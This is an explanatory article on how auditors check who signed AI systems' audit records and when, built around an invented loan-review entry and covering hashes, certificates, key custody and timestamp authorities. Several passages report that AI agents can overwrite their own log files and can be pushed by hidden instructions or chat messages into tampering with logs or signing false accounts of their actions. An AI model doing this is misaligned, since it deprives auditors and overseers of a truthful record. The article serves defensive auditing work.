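# Checking who signed an AI system's audit records and when they were made

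## What does an audit record claim, and how can it be false?

An audit record is a log entry stating that an AI system, or a person overseeing it, did something at a given time. For example, software might write one when a lender's scoring model refuses a loan, an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as email or a command line) sends a message, or an employee approves a payment. The organisation that runs the AI system (the operator) usually holds these logs, and auditors, regulators and courts read them months later to find out what happened. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guides ask for: the agent's identity, the human who authorised the action, the data it used, the operation, the outcome of any policy check, and a tamper-evident timestamp.

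The auditor was not there when the event took place, so the value of an entry depends on how much of it someone can check without taking the operator's word. Cryptography helps check part of an entry, but people often assume it verifies the whole entry.

Take an invented case. In September 2026 a lender gives an auditor an entry dated 3 March 2026, 14:02 UTC, which states that a person reviewed an AI system's refusal of a loan. The entry carries a digital signature, and the signature passes its mathematical check. By handing the entry over, the lender makes five separate claims:

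1. **Authorship.** The holder of a particular key, entitled to sign loan reviews, signed the entry.
2. **Integrity.** Nobody has changed the entry since then.
3. **Date.** The entry existed on 3 March at 14:02.
4. **Completeness.** No other entry that belongs beside it is missing from the log.
5. **Truth.** A person really did review the refusal.

A valid signature is evidence of a record's integrity and, once the auditor knows whose key it was, of its authorship. By itself, it is not evidence of the record's date, completeness or truth. Financial auditors have long distinguished some of these properties. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows the distinction between occurrence (the events in the books happened) and completeness (the books hold every event) from an international auditing standard. An auditor tests occurrence by looking for outside evidence of a recorded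 event, and tests completeness by starting from outside evidence of an event and looking for its entry.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trust anchors

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function takes a string of bytes of any length and returns a value of fixed length. If someone changes "14:02" to "14:03" in the loan entry, the hash changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the federal rules for hash functions, and its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody should be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. An auditor who noted the entry's hash in March could therefore recognise the same entry in September without having seen the text in the meantime.

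A digital signature ties such a fingerprint to a key. The signer owns a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Write *m* for the bytes of the loan entry and H(*m*) for their hash. In most schemes the procedure is then:

1. The signer's software computes H(*m*).
2. It combines H(*m*) with the private key to produce the signature *s*.
3. The auditor receives *m* and *s*, computes H(*m*) afresh, and runs a check that takes the public key, H(*m*) and *s* and returns yes or no.

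If the signature check returns yes, someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. If a single bit has changed, the auditor's hash differs from the signer's and the check returns no.

The arithmetic that checks a signature doesn't establish who owns the key. NIST therefore separates *verification*, which is the arithmetic alone, from *validation*, which adds assurance that the supposed signer owns the key pair and possesses the private key. In NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A forger could just as easily create a key pair, sign the loan entry and name the key file "credit officer".

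Certificates deal with this problem. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party for a given period and, often, a given purpose. A certification authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues and signs it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format that most of the internet uses. The authority's signature protects the certificate's contents, including its expiry date, so a user can fetch it over an untrusted network and check it on arrival.

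But that check needs the authority's own public key, which may need a certificate from a further authority. The chain has to end at a trust anchor, a key that the auditor accepts in advance. The definitions in NIST's *trust anchor* glossary entry include a key that people trust because a manufacturer built it into hardware or software, or because they received it by a separate secure route, rather than because another trusted party vouches for it. For the loan entry, the chain might run from the reviewer's key to the lender's internal authority to an anchor on the auditor's computer. If the lender runs the authority at the top, an auditor who accepts that anchor is trusting the lender to name its own signers. Even a sound chain establishes only whose key it is. It doesn't establish whether the key had signing authority, the right to sign this kind of record at this time.

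### Bytes and events

The signature algorithm uses only a key and the bytes being signed, so it can't check the time or whether a recorded event happened. It processes "a person reviewed the refusal" the same way as "nobody reviewed the refusal".

The same goes for a date such as "3 March 2026, 14:02 UTC". Some program read it from a clock that somebody could set, then wrote it into the entry before signing. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), a NIST guide, states that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance that the signer used the key at that time, unless there is independent reason to trust the time. The rule still holds, although NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing the guide because newer standards from other bodies cover timestamps more fully.

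*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks each organisation in a shared system to sign the records of its own agents. According to the paper, a signature shows that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, but does not prove that the action happened. This commitment is useful because a lender that signs a false entry will find it hard to disown later. However, anyone reading the entry still has only the lender's word that it is true.

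A reviewer also depends on software to turn what is on the screen into data and sign it with the reviewer's key. If the software signs something different from what the screen shows, the record carries the reviewer's signature on a statement the reviewer never read.

### How the loan entry could be false

*A changed date.* In September, somebody at the lender notices that a review either never took place or was never recorded. They write the entry, date it 3 March and sign it. Giving a record a date earlier than when it was made is called backdating. The signature check passes because the right key signed the entry and nobody has changed the text since.

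An audit record can be false because someone edited a real entry. Suppose an entry from March recorded that the system refused a loan automatically, with no review, and someone later changes the wording. If the editor leaves the old signature in place, the signature check fails. Signatures handle this case best. But an editor who also has the private key can sign the new version, which will then pass the check.

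If an operator alters one entry in a log, it may be inconsistent with the entries around it, for instance where each entry contains the hash of the one before it (a hash chain). The operator can avoid this by regenerating the entire log. In September, for example, they could recreate every entry since March with consistent dates, hashes and signatures. Zhao describes a signed and chained agent log in which every entry verifies, and observes that without a checkpoint held by somebody independent, the auditor cannot rule out a rewritten chain.

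*An omitted entry.* The loan entry might be accurate while the log lacks another, made at 14:05, recording that the reviewer recommended granting the loan and a manager overruled the recommendation. Entries can be omitted without bad intent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent's tools and record what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for software tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, the records of 19 of 28 runs looked complete and orderly but lacked tool calls the model had made, for this reason or a similar one.

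*A genuine signature can cover an untrue statement.* Suppose the entitled key signed an entry on 3 March at 14:02 and nobody has altered or removed anything since, but the entry says a person looked at the refusal and no one did. The entry would pass every test of authorship, integrity and date. Dai and colleagues deliberately produced this situation by adding a hash chain to protect the log of a coding harness called aider, then rigging the harness to log falsehoods during its runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

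A record can also be untrue to a lesser degree, and the loan entry is especially open to this. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's account, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, holds no approval for that email. The confirmation shows little more than that the interface registered an event under that account. Even a proper approval on the server would not show what the employee understood. "Reviewed" in the loan entry could also mean anything from spending forty minutes with the applicant's file to clicking a button once.

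Zhao also proves a limit on what the operator's own records can establish. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, a person approved the action, and in the other nobody did, but the operator's system wrote the same line anyway. Because the records are identical, any decision rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict for both histories, and "supported" would be wrong for one of them. A rule that never errs must therefore return "undecidable". Likewise, an auditor who has only the lender's signed entry cannot determine whether the review took place.

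The proof's model allows the audited party to omit actions and log approvals that nobody gave, but assumes that it never records an action of its own that it did not take. An auditor can hardly make that assumption about an entry that first appears six months after the event.

### Late records

A record made after the event, called a post-hoc record, can still be accurate and honest. Suppose the lender's logging system was down on 3 March and the credit officer wrote on 10 March, "Reviewed this refusal on 3 March at about 14:00; entered late because of an outage." The entry has one date for the review and another for the writing, and both can be correct. An auditor would probably give it less weight than a note written on the day, because the officer could have forgotten details or had second thoughts during the week.

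The same words become a fabricated record once somebody presents them as made on 3 March, even if the review did take place, because the writer has falsified the date. A record's value as evidence often depends on its date. An entry from March shows what the lender recorded before any complaint arrived, whereas one from September may show only what the lender wishes it had recorded. Backdating can be honest in other settings, as when the parties to a contract agree that it took effect before they signed, but there too honesty depends on everyone knowing the real date of signing.

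*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* surveys compliance guides that call for recording each relevant event when it happens rather than reconstructing it after the workflow has finished. This is good practice for the operator, but a rule against late entries also gives staff who didn't record an event on time a reason to hide the delay from the auditor. Giving the log separate fields for "time of event" and "time of writing" removes some of the temptation.

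### Who could forge it

**The operator** has the most ways to falsify a record. It controls the storage, the signing keys, the clocks and often the certification authority, and it employs the people whom the auditor will interview, so it could falsify the loan entry in every way described above. It cannot alter material that others hold, such as the letter the applicant received or a hash that an outside service signed in March. Zhao therefore asks for a second record from an independent writer, and counts a mail gateway or authorization server run by another team in the same firm as independent. This works when the suspect is one team and its agent, but much less well when the suspect is the lender's management, which can give orders to both teams.

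**An intruder with the private key** can sign any statement with any date, and checking the signature will not distinguish it from the real signer's work. To add or delete entries in the lender's log, the intruder also needs access to its storage. Even then, the intruder cannot alter backups and copies kept elsewhere. A dishonest operator can also disown a genuine but awkward entry by claiming that a thief signed it.

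**An AI agent that can write to its own log** controls the text of the file, and perhaps the order and timing of entries. It may have no signing key, but its false entries will still be signed if another program signs whatever is in the file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents write their transcripts, the running records of their inputs, outputs and actions, into files that the agents' own tools can modify. An outsider can also get an agent to alter its log. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four general-purpose agents that run on users' machines. Using only the chat channel, they tampered with the log files of three: OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. They gave each attack up to three tries and counted it as successful if any one worked, so the result shows that the attack is possible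 but not how often it would work.

Operating systems commonly restrict who may write to a log and can mark the file so that programs may add lines but not change old ones. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep their logs in a simple JSON text file without comparable protection, and a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum that the harness computed. NIST's cybersecurity centre has asked for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If the lender had used one of the thirteen, the auditor would have received its entry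 in September as a line of text with no signature to check.

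## How does an auditor establish that a key was entitled to sign?

Suppose the lender hands over the loan entry as a small file in JSON, a common text format made of named fields. With it come a signature and a certificate. The certificate ties the signing key to a credit officer, J. Osei, from 1 January to 30 June 2026, and the lender's own certification authority issued it. To decide whether the key had signing authority on 3 March, the auditor makes six checks:

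1. Rebuild the exact bytes that the signer signed.
2. Verify the signature over those bytes.
3. Follow the certificates from the signing key to a trust anchor.
4. Check that the certificate was in force, and that nobody had revoked it, when the key signed.
5. Check that the key's purpose covers loan reviews.
6. Find out who could have used the key.

Software does the first two almost instantly. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) measured a median time of 0.28 milliseconds on a laptop to verify one signed action record (an entry signed when an AI agent acts). The other four depend on facts outside the file.

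### Rebuilding the signed bytes

A signature covers bytes, and the same JSON data can be written as many different byte sequences. A program may reorder the fields, add spaces or write 4.50 as 4.5 without changing what the data mean. If the lender's database later exports the entry with its fields in a different order, the hash changes and the signature check fails, even though nobody tampered with the entry.

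One remedy is to wrap the signed bytes in an encoding that other programs leave alone. Another is to agree on a single canonical form, which the signer computes before signing and the auditor computes again before checking. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form. It removes the spaces between elements, writes every number and string in one fixed way, sorts the fields of each object by name, and leaves the order of lists alone. Here is part of a loan entry before and after:

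```
{"time": "2026-03-03T14:02:00Z", "action": "review", "rate": 4.50}
{"action":"review","rate":4.5,"time":"2026-03-03T14:02:00Z"}
```

The scheme can alter long reference numbers stored as JSON numbers. It uses a standard number format that cannot represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. The records of two different loans could then yield the same signed bytes. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

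The auditor also has to know which encoding the signer used. The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses its own encoding, which replaces accented letters with escape codes. JCS keeps the letters, so a record containing the name "Müller" hashes differently under the two encodings. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format with two layouts. In the newer layout the signature covers only the part called the payload, and in the older one it covers the whole record except the signature itself. An auditor who applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine record, so a failure at this stage is a reason to check the encoding and layout before suspecting anyone.

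Farley's document is an Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not a standard, and neither are most of the proposals for AI agents below.

While rebuilding the signed bytes, the auditor should note which fields they include. In Farley's newer layout, for instance, the algorithm's name and the key's identifier are outside the signed part. If the lender's system had left out the date or the reviewer's name, anyone could change them later and the signature would still pass.

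### When the key comes with the log

The auditor can most easily get the public key from the operator, who is already sending the log, but relying on the operator for the key makes the check circular. In September, someone at the lender could generate a new key pair, invent a year of entries, sign them all, and send them with the public key, and every signature would verify.

A certificate from the lender's own authority does not prove that a key was entitled to sign if the lender supplied the authority's key along with the records. The lender could have issued the certificate in September with a validity period starting on 1 January.

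The IETF draft *The Agent Record* (2026), which describes public logs of AI agents' histories, counts a verification as anchored only if at least one key reached the verifier by a channel that the file under test does not control. If every key came from the file, checking software must label the result "unanchored", however many signatures pass. Farley forbids checkers to accept a key carried inside a record unless something independent confirms it, and calls a signature checked with an unconfirmed key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

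Programmers make this mistake easily. Two outside reviewers of the checking software published with *The Agent Record* each found a different place where the software tested a signature against a key from the file under test. The project's own review then found the same fault in the documented default command. Farley added his ban after a public stress test exposed the gap in an earlier revision. An auditor who uses a checking tool, especially one the operator supplies, should ask which key it used for each signature and where that key came from.

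**Getting the key by another route** is one remedy. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) lists four ways of delivering a key for signed web requests: inside the message, through a key set published at a web address, through a chain of certificates, or through a signed delegation token. A key inside the message supports only pseudonymous checks, which can show that the same key signed two messages but not whose key it is. A key set fetched from the lender's website over a properly authenticated connection shows that the lender published the key, but not when, because the lender could have replaced the file the evening before the audit.

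**Registering the key before the period under audit** deals with that. Suppose a regulator, the previous auditor or a public log received the hash of the lender's root certificate in December 2025. A root that the lender creates in September 2026 will have a different hash, and the auditor will see the mismatch. Several designs make such registration routine:

- *The Agent Record* requires the log itself to record when an agent adopts, replaces or revokes a key, and outsiders countersign the log.
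- Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a proposed internet standard, require transparency logs to record their own trust anchors, so that auditors can later repeat the checks made at registration.
- *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry would hold the public keys of each entity's management, with the state or a body it designates as the root of trust.

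A registry helps only if somebody controls who can register a key. Liu and Yu assume such control and state that without it, nobody can tell an impostor's key from a legitimate one. Early registration rules out a key invented in September, but it does not stop the lender from backdating an entry with its properly registered key.

### In force on which date?

Osei's certificate expired on 30 June, and the auditor is looking at it in September. The key was in force when it signed if it did so within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation.

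Much checking software puts today's date in place of *t*. This makes sense when someone is about to visit a website, but it would reject every record whose certificate has since expired. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature may fail after its expiry date even though what it covers is still valid. Farley therefore recommends that a checker refuse a record that is too old, with a suggested limit of 24 hours, when an agent presents it as current permission to act. For an auditor examining the past, Farley recommends no age limit, only that the auditor report the record's age.

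The opposite error is to use the date written in the entry, which anyone who still has an expired key can set to suit.

The auditor therefore needs outside evidence of *t*, but not its exact value. If an independent party held the signed entry on some date *u*, then *t* ≤ *u*, and *u* only has to fall before both the expiry and any revocation. With proof that the signed entry existed on 4 March, the expired certificate would fully support it. That proof would not rule out a signature made before 1 January, but an entry about a refusal in March could hardly have existed then. The usual evidence is a timestamp token from an outside service, which the next section explains. Without such evidence, the auditor knows only that *t* came before the handover in September, and part of that period is after the certificate expired.

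Figuera applies the same reasoning to revocation. In Sello, his proposed system for signed action records, a public log timestamps each record when it is added. A checker rejects any record added at or after revocation, whatever date the signer wrote. Records added earlier remain valid. A later section covers the separate problem of what a thief could sign before anyone noticed the key was stolen.

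Certification authorities may drop a revoked certificate from their revocation lists after it expires. If a certificate expired in June, its absence from a list downloaded in September is therefore weak evidence that it was never revoked. The auditor should ask for the lists published while the certificate was valid, preferably copies kept by someone other than the lender.

Short-lived certificates depend on dates most of all. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a certification authority called Fulcio. The signer logs in through an identity provider, Fulcio issues a certificate that ties that identity to a new key for about ten minutes, and the signer's software then discards the private key. A thief has very little time to use the key, and there is seldom anything to revoke. But every such certificate has expired by the time an auditor sees it, so the auditor can't rely on the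 signature without a date from an outside source. The auditor also has to trust the identity provider. If the lender runs it, an administrator may be able to log in as Osei. Figuera expects services that sign records of agents' calls to settle on this approach, and uses a simple signed list of keys in the meantime.

### The Windows driver case

A failure in Windows shows what happens when a checker lets the signer choose *t*. A kernel driver is software that runs in the core of the operating system with complete access to the machine, so Windows requires drivers to carry a trusted signature. Starting with Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft required new drivers to go through its own portal, where it checks and signs them. To keep older hardware working, it allowed exceptions, including one for drivers signed with a certificate that was issued before 29 July 2015 and led back to an authority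 Microsoft still recognised.

In 2023 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that several groups of attackers had used this exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without submitting them to Microsoft. They signed the drivers with old certificates that nobody had revoked and used freely available tools to falsify the signing date. More than a dozen such certificates, with their private keys and passwords, were in a file on GitHub. Some had leaked from the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2015. A companion report described one of the drivers, RedDriver, which redirected victims' browser traffic to the attackers' program on the same machine and had been active since at least 2021.

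The certificates were real and led to a recognised authority, but the signing dates were false. Microsoft's policy accepted old certificates so that old drivers would keep working, but Microsoft had no reliable way to tell an old driver from a new one with a backdated signature. Comparing the signing date with the driver's compilation date sometimes exposes a forgery, according to Cisco Talos, but a forger can alter the compilation date too.

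Microsoft first blocked the certificates in the report but left the exception in place. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced Microsoft's broader remedy: Windows would stop trusting drivers from the old signing programme by default. The programme had left driver publishers to store their own private keys, which led to theft and abuse. It had ended in 2021 and all its certificates had expired, but Windows still trusted them in some situations. Current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 accept drivers that Microsoft has certified and signed, plus a list of reputable older ones.

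The change takes effect at different times on different machines. As Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains, Windows at first only records which drivers it would have blocked. It starts blocking after 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two on a server, and the count returns to zero whenever the machine loads a driver that would fail. A computer that regularly uses such a driver may therefore never start blocking.

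An auditor who accepts Osei's expired certificate because the entry is dated 3 March makes the mistake that Microsoft made.

### What was the key for?

Cooper and colleagues define a certificate format with fields for key usage, such as signing data or signing other certificates, and for extended key usage, such as signing software or identifying a web server. An auditor should reject a loan review signed with a web server's key, even if the certificate is genuine and current.

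These standard purposes are broad, and none of them means "may record human reviews of loan refusals", so the lender has to define that permission somewhere else, for example in a table of which key may sign which kind of record and between which dates. The auditor needs the table as it stood on 3 March. If Osei had moved to the marketing department on 1 March, the certificate would still have been valid, but the authority to sign loan reviews would have ended two days before the entry. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, ask for audit records that capture authorization as a "time-evolving state" and follow its changes from one organisation to the next. The lender could rewrite its table as easily as its log, so an old copy held by somebody else is also useful.

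The purpose of a signed statement also limits what it can support. Farley's format is mainly for gateways, programs that decide whether an agent may use a tool. An "allow" record shows that the gateway permitted the action. The auditor needs a second record, made afterwards, to establish whether the agent carried it out and what happened. Similarly, if the key on the loan entry belongs to the lender's policy software, the auditor should ask how that software could determine that a person had reviewed anything.

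Readers can also mistake a person named in a record for its signer. The lender's logging server might sign an entry that reads "approved by J. Osei", but Osei's name is only part of what the server signed. Farley would count Osei as independent support only if the entry contains Osei's own signature, the auditor got Osei's public key from elsewhere, the key is outside the server's control, and the signature verifies. Even then, Osei's signature in Farley's format covers only Osei's claim and not the record around it, so someone could copy a genuine signed claim into many different records.

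### Who could use the key?

Osei's certificate shows that the lender gave Osei a key, but not who used the key to sign on a given day. If the key is stored on a server and a nightly program can use it, the signature is evidence only that the server signed.

*The Agent Record* proposes that registries publish a custody note for every key, stating who or what holds it: the agent, the platform that runs the agent, a cloud key service, a hardware device, or a group of whom a set number must cooperate. Checking software must show the note beside each result. The draft doesn't say how to test whether the note is true, so an auditor needs other evidence. Useful evidence includes the list of accounts that could request a signature on 3 March, the key service's own log of requests, and the names of the administrators who could have added themselves to the list. Keeping the key in hardware makes it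 harder to copy, but anyone whose requests the device accepts can still get signatures from it.

If an AI agent holds the key that signs its own records, a hidden instruction in a web page or email can make it sign a false account of what it did. Figuera likewise objects that the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. The existing schemes he surveys differ widely in where they keep the key, and the table's last column follows from who holds it.

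| Scheme | Who holds the signing key | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Passport System | The agent | The agent, or anyone who controls it |
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | The operator |
| Pipelock | A separate process that the operator runs beside the agent | The operator |
| AgentROA | A gateway at the edge of the operator's network | The operator |
| Sello (Figuera's own) | The outside service that the agent calls | That service |

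In Liu and Yu's design, the software that hosts the agent holds the signing key. This software hashes each output as it releases it, and the software, not the agent, fills in the record's fields and signs it. An agent that an attacker has taken over can still release a harmful message, but the record will match that message. The design assumes the hosting software can be trusted, so it offers no protection against an operator who alters that software, as Dai and colleagues altered their coding harness.

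Sello does protect against the operator, because the mail provider or payment service on the other end signs what it received. But the service could collude with the operator, an agent that calls no service leaves no record, and according to Figuera no service had adopted the scheme as of May 2026. Sello also would not help with the loan entry, because a person reading a file inside the lender's office doesn't call an outside service.

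### Delegation to other agents

Agents pass work to one another, sometimes across company boundaries. Suppose the lender's agent asks a credit-data firm's agent for a report, and the firm's agent signs a record naming the lender as the requester. An auditor has to establish that the firm's key signed the record and that the lender made the request. If only the firm signs the record linking the request to the lender, a thief with the firm's key can invent requests from any lender.

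Liu and Yu compared three ways of recording such links. In two of them, each record uses hashes to commit to the earlier ones, and only the company receiving the task signs. Both accepted the thief's invented request. The third, which requires both companies to sign the link, rejected it. In a test of the third design with working agents on one machine, all 30 genuine tasks passed its checks, and a forgery made with the receiving company's key alone failed. The average task took 813 milliseconds instead of 771, about 5 per cent more. A thief who has both companies' keys defeats all three designs.

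When a permission passes through a chain of agents, an auditor needs evidence of each earlier step. Many systems use OAuth, a protocol in which a server issues a token that lets a program act for someone else. In the delegation scheme that the IETF draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) builds on, a token can list the successive agents but has a standard place only for the key of the agent now presenting it. The draft would add a signed record for each step, showing which server added that agent and which key the step was tied to. An auditor could then check each step like any other signature, including whether the delegating party had the right to pass on that task on that day.

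### Replacing keys

Organisations sometimes change their signing keys, but an auditor should still be able to use a retired key to verify records signed while it was in use. In Figuera's design each new key gets a new identifier, and the registry keeps the old ones for checking old records. The auditor therefore needs the history of the lender's keys. A directory that lists only the current keys is of little use for checking records from March, and anyone who can edit it can replace a key without leaving a trace.

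*The Agent Record* recommends that when a witness, an independent party that countersigns a log, replaces its key, both the outgoing and the incoming key sign the change and the log record it, because one signature shows only that one party wanted the change. If an agent has lost all its keys, a successor can take over its identity only through a recovery arrangement logged before the loss. A registry that restores the identity any other way must record that as an administrative decision and may not present it as cryptographic continuity.

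An operator may also re-sign old entries with a new key. The text may be genuine, but the new signature was made months after the entry. The log's design determines whether the auditor can detect this. Farley has each entry include a hash of the whole previous record, including its signature, so re-signing one entry breaks its link to the next. If the hash covered only the text, the link would stay intact and the re-signed entry would look like the original.

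### The result for the loan entry

Suppose the auditor rebuilds the bytes of the lender's entry correctly and the signature verifies. The lender's root certificate matches the hash that the regulator received in December 2025. A copy of the role table that the previous auditor kept in April lists Osei in credit review throughout March, and the revocation lists up to 30 June do not include the certificate. The key service's settings allowed only Osei and two administrators to request signatures with this key.

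The auditor can conclude that one of those three people, or someone using their access, caused the key to sign this entry. If that happened by 30 June, the certificate was in force. But the only evidence that the key signed in March is the date inside the entry, and an administrator could have typed that date in September. Until the auditor finds outside evidence of the date, the auditor can't tell whether the key was entitled to sign.

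## How can a record's date be proved from outside?

To decide whether Osei's key was authorized to sign, the auditor still needs to know when the signature was made, and the lender's own clock cannot prove that. Outside evidence can set a latest possible date, an earliest possible date, or both, and each needs a different method. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, the owner of a document can show that it existed before some moment only by using it to cause an event that other people can observe, and can show that it was made after some moment only if it describes an event that nobody could have predicted.

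Sending the loan entry's hash to an outside service on 3 March would prove that the entry existed by that date. Including a random number that somebody else published on 3 March would prove that the entry was written no earlier. The latest possible date matters most to an auditor who suspects backdating, because an entry written in September and dated March could not have proof that it existed in March.

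### A signed token from a timestamp authority

A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the time at which it received it. The standard protocol, usually called RFC 3161, comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. For the loan entry it would run as follows:

1. The lender's software hashes Osei's signature on the entry. It sends the authority this hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
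2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the entry.
3. It puts the hash, the time in UTC, the nonce, a serial number and the name of its operating policy into a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The lender's software checks the authority's signature and certificate, and confirms that the token contains the hash and nonce it sent. If so, it stores the token beside the entry.

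The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

In September the auditor hashes Osei's signature again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature with a key that did not come from the lender. A token dated 3 March, 14:02:40, would also show that Osei signed before the certificate expired on 30 June.

Adams and colleagues apply the token to the signature itself, within minutes or hours of signing. If the software had sent a hash of the entry's text alone, the token would date only the text, and somebody could still have added the signature in September.

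A token can include the accuracy of its time, down to microseconds. If the time is 14:02:40 and the accuracy is one second, the authority made the token between 14:02:39 and 14:02:41. An auditor can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless the authority guarantees that its tokens sort by time.

This proof depends on the authority keeping an accurate clock, protecting its key and acting honestly. A bribed authority, or a thief with its key, could sign a token in September but date it 3 March, and the token would still pass every check above. The protocol also lets an organisation run an authority for internal use, but a token from the lender's own server would add very little evidence beyond the lender's own date.

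Adams and colleagues suggest two ways to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones after an authority's key is stolen. First, the authority can keep a list of every token it has issued. This would expose a thief's forgeries, but a dishonest authority could add its own forgeries to the list. Second, users can get tokens from two authorities, which also protects against a dishonest authority unless the two collude. Serial numbers are of limited help because the protocol requires them to be unique but not to run in order.

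### What EU law adds

Article 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) covers electronic timestamps as evidence. A court may not reject one solely because it is electronic, or solely because it falls short of the "qualified" grade. For a qualified timestamp, the law presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data are intact, so anyone who disputes the date has to bring evidence against it.

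Better Regulation's *Article 42 Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps* (2024), a legal information service's copy of the current text, lists the conditions for that grade. The timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data, and its time source must be accurate and linked to UTC. A qualified provider, meaning one given that status by a supervisory body, must sign or seal the timestamp or use an equivalent method.

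*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) contains the technical details. Supervisory bodies presume that a provider complies with the law if it follows the listed standards, though it may show compliance in other ways. The standards require support for RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection, signing keys inside certified hardware, a vulnerability scan every quarter and a penetration test every year. A qualified token must also contain a statement that it is qualified. If the lender's token contains one, the auditor should still confirm the provider's status, because any authority could insert the statement.

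The presumption covers the date and the integrity of the data. It gives no support to the claim that a person reviewed the loan.

### Linking each timestamp to the next

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a way to constrain a dishonest timestamping service. Each certificate includes the hash submitted by the previous client, which nobody, including the service, could have known in advance. The service therefore cannot add a backdated certificate without contradicting certificates that other people already hold.

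In their scheme the service answers request number *n* by signing the certificate

C*ₙ* = (*n*, *tₙ*, *idₙ*, *yₙ*; L*ₙ*)

Here *tₙ* is the time, *idₙ* identifies the client, and *yₙ* is the hash that the client sent. L*ₙ* is the link to the previous request:

L*ₙ* = (*tₙ₋₁*, *idₙ₋₁*, *yₙ₋₁*, H(L*ₙ₋₁*))

Once the next request arrives, the service also gives the client the identity of the next client. An auditor who doubts certificate *n* can ask that next client for certificate *n* + 1 and check that it contains *yₙ*. If doubt remains, the auditor can continue along the chain in either direction.

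The lender could bribe such a service in September to insert the loan entry between requests 5,000 and 5,001, both from 3 March. But the client who made request 5,001 has held a certificate since March that names 5,000 as the previous request. To fit the new entry in, the service would have to either find two different inputs with the same hash or invent a chain of clients and certificates longer than even the most suspicious auditor would follow.

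The scheme works only if at least some clients keep their certificates and respond when an auditor contacts them. Haber and Stornetta reduce this dependence by linking each certificate to several neighbours instead of one, so the auditor can check with any of them. The links alone show only that a request came between the one before it and the one after it, so they date it less precisely when the service receives few requests.

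Their second scheme needs no central service. A public formula turns the document's hash into a list of *k* other clients, who each sign the hash and the time as witnesses. Since the hash determines the witnesses, a forger has to keep altering the document until the formula picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of all clients would cooperate in a fraud, the forger needs about (1/*ε*)*ᵏ* attempts. With half the clients corrupt and 40 witnesses, that is about a trillion.

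In Bayer and colleagues' scheme, the auditor checks a newspaper instead of making telephone calls. The service combines many hashes in a Merkle tree, which the next section explains, and prints the single value at the top of the tree in the newspaper. Each client keeps its document and a short list of other hashes, about twenty when a million documents share the tree, and can recompute the printed value from them. Libraries keep the newspaper, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has run a chain of this kind since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show the chain's hash at that time in the *New York Times*.

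When a time-stamping service prints a hash in a newspaper, the auditor no longer has to trust the service to keep a key secret. According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, security depends instead on one-way hash functions and reliable access to certain hash values. The newspaper's date sets a firm limit on backdating. A service that publishes once a week could still label a Friday document as Monday's, and only certificates held by other clients would contradict it. But it could not date a September document to March, because the March hashes would already be in print.

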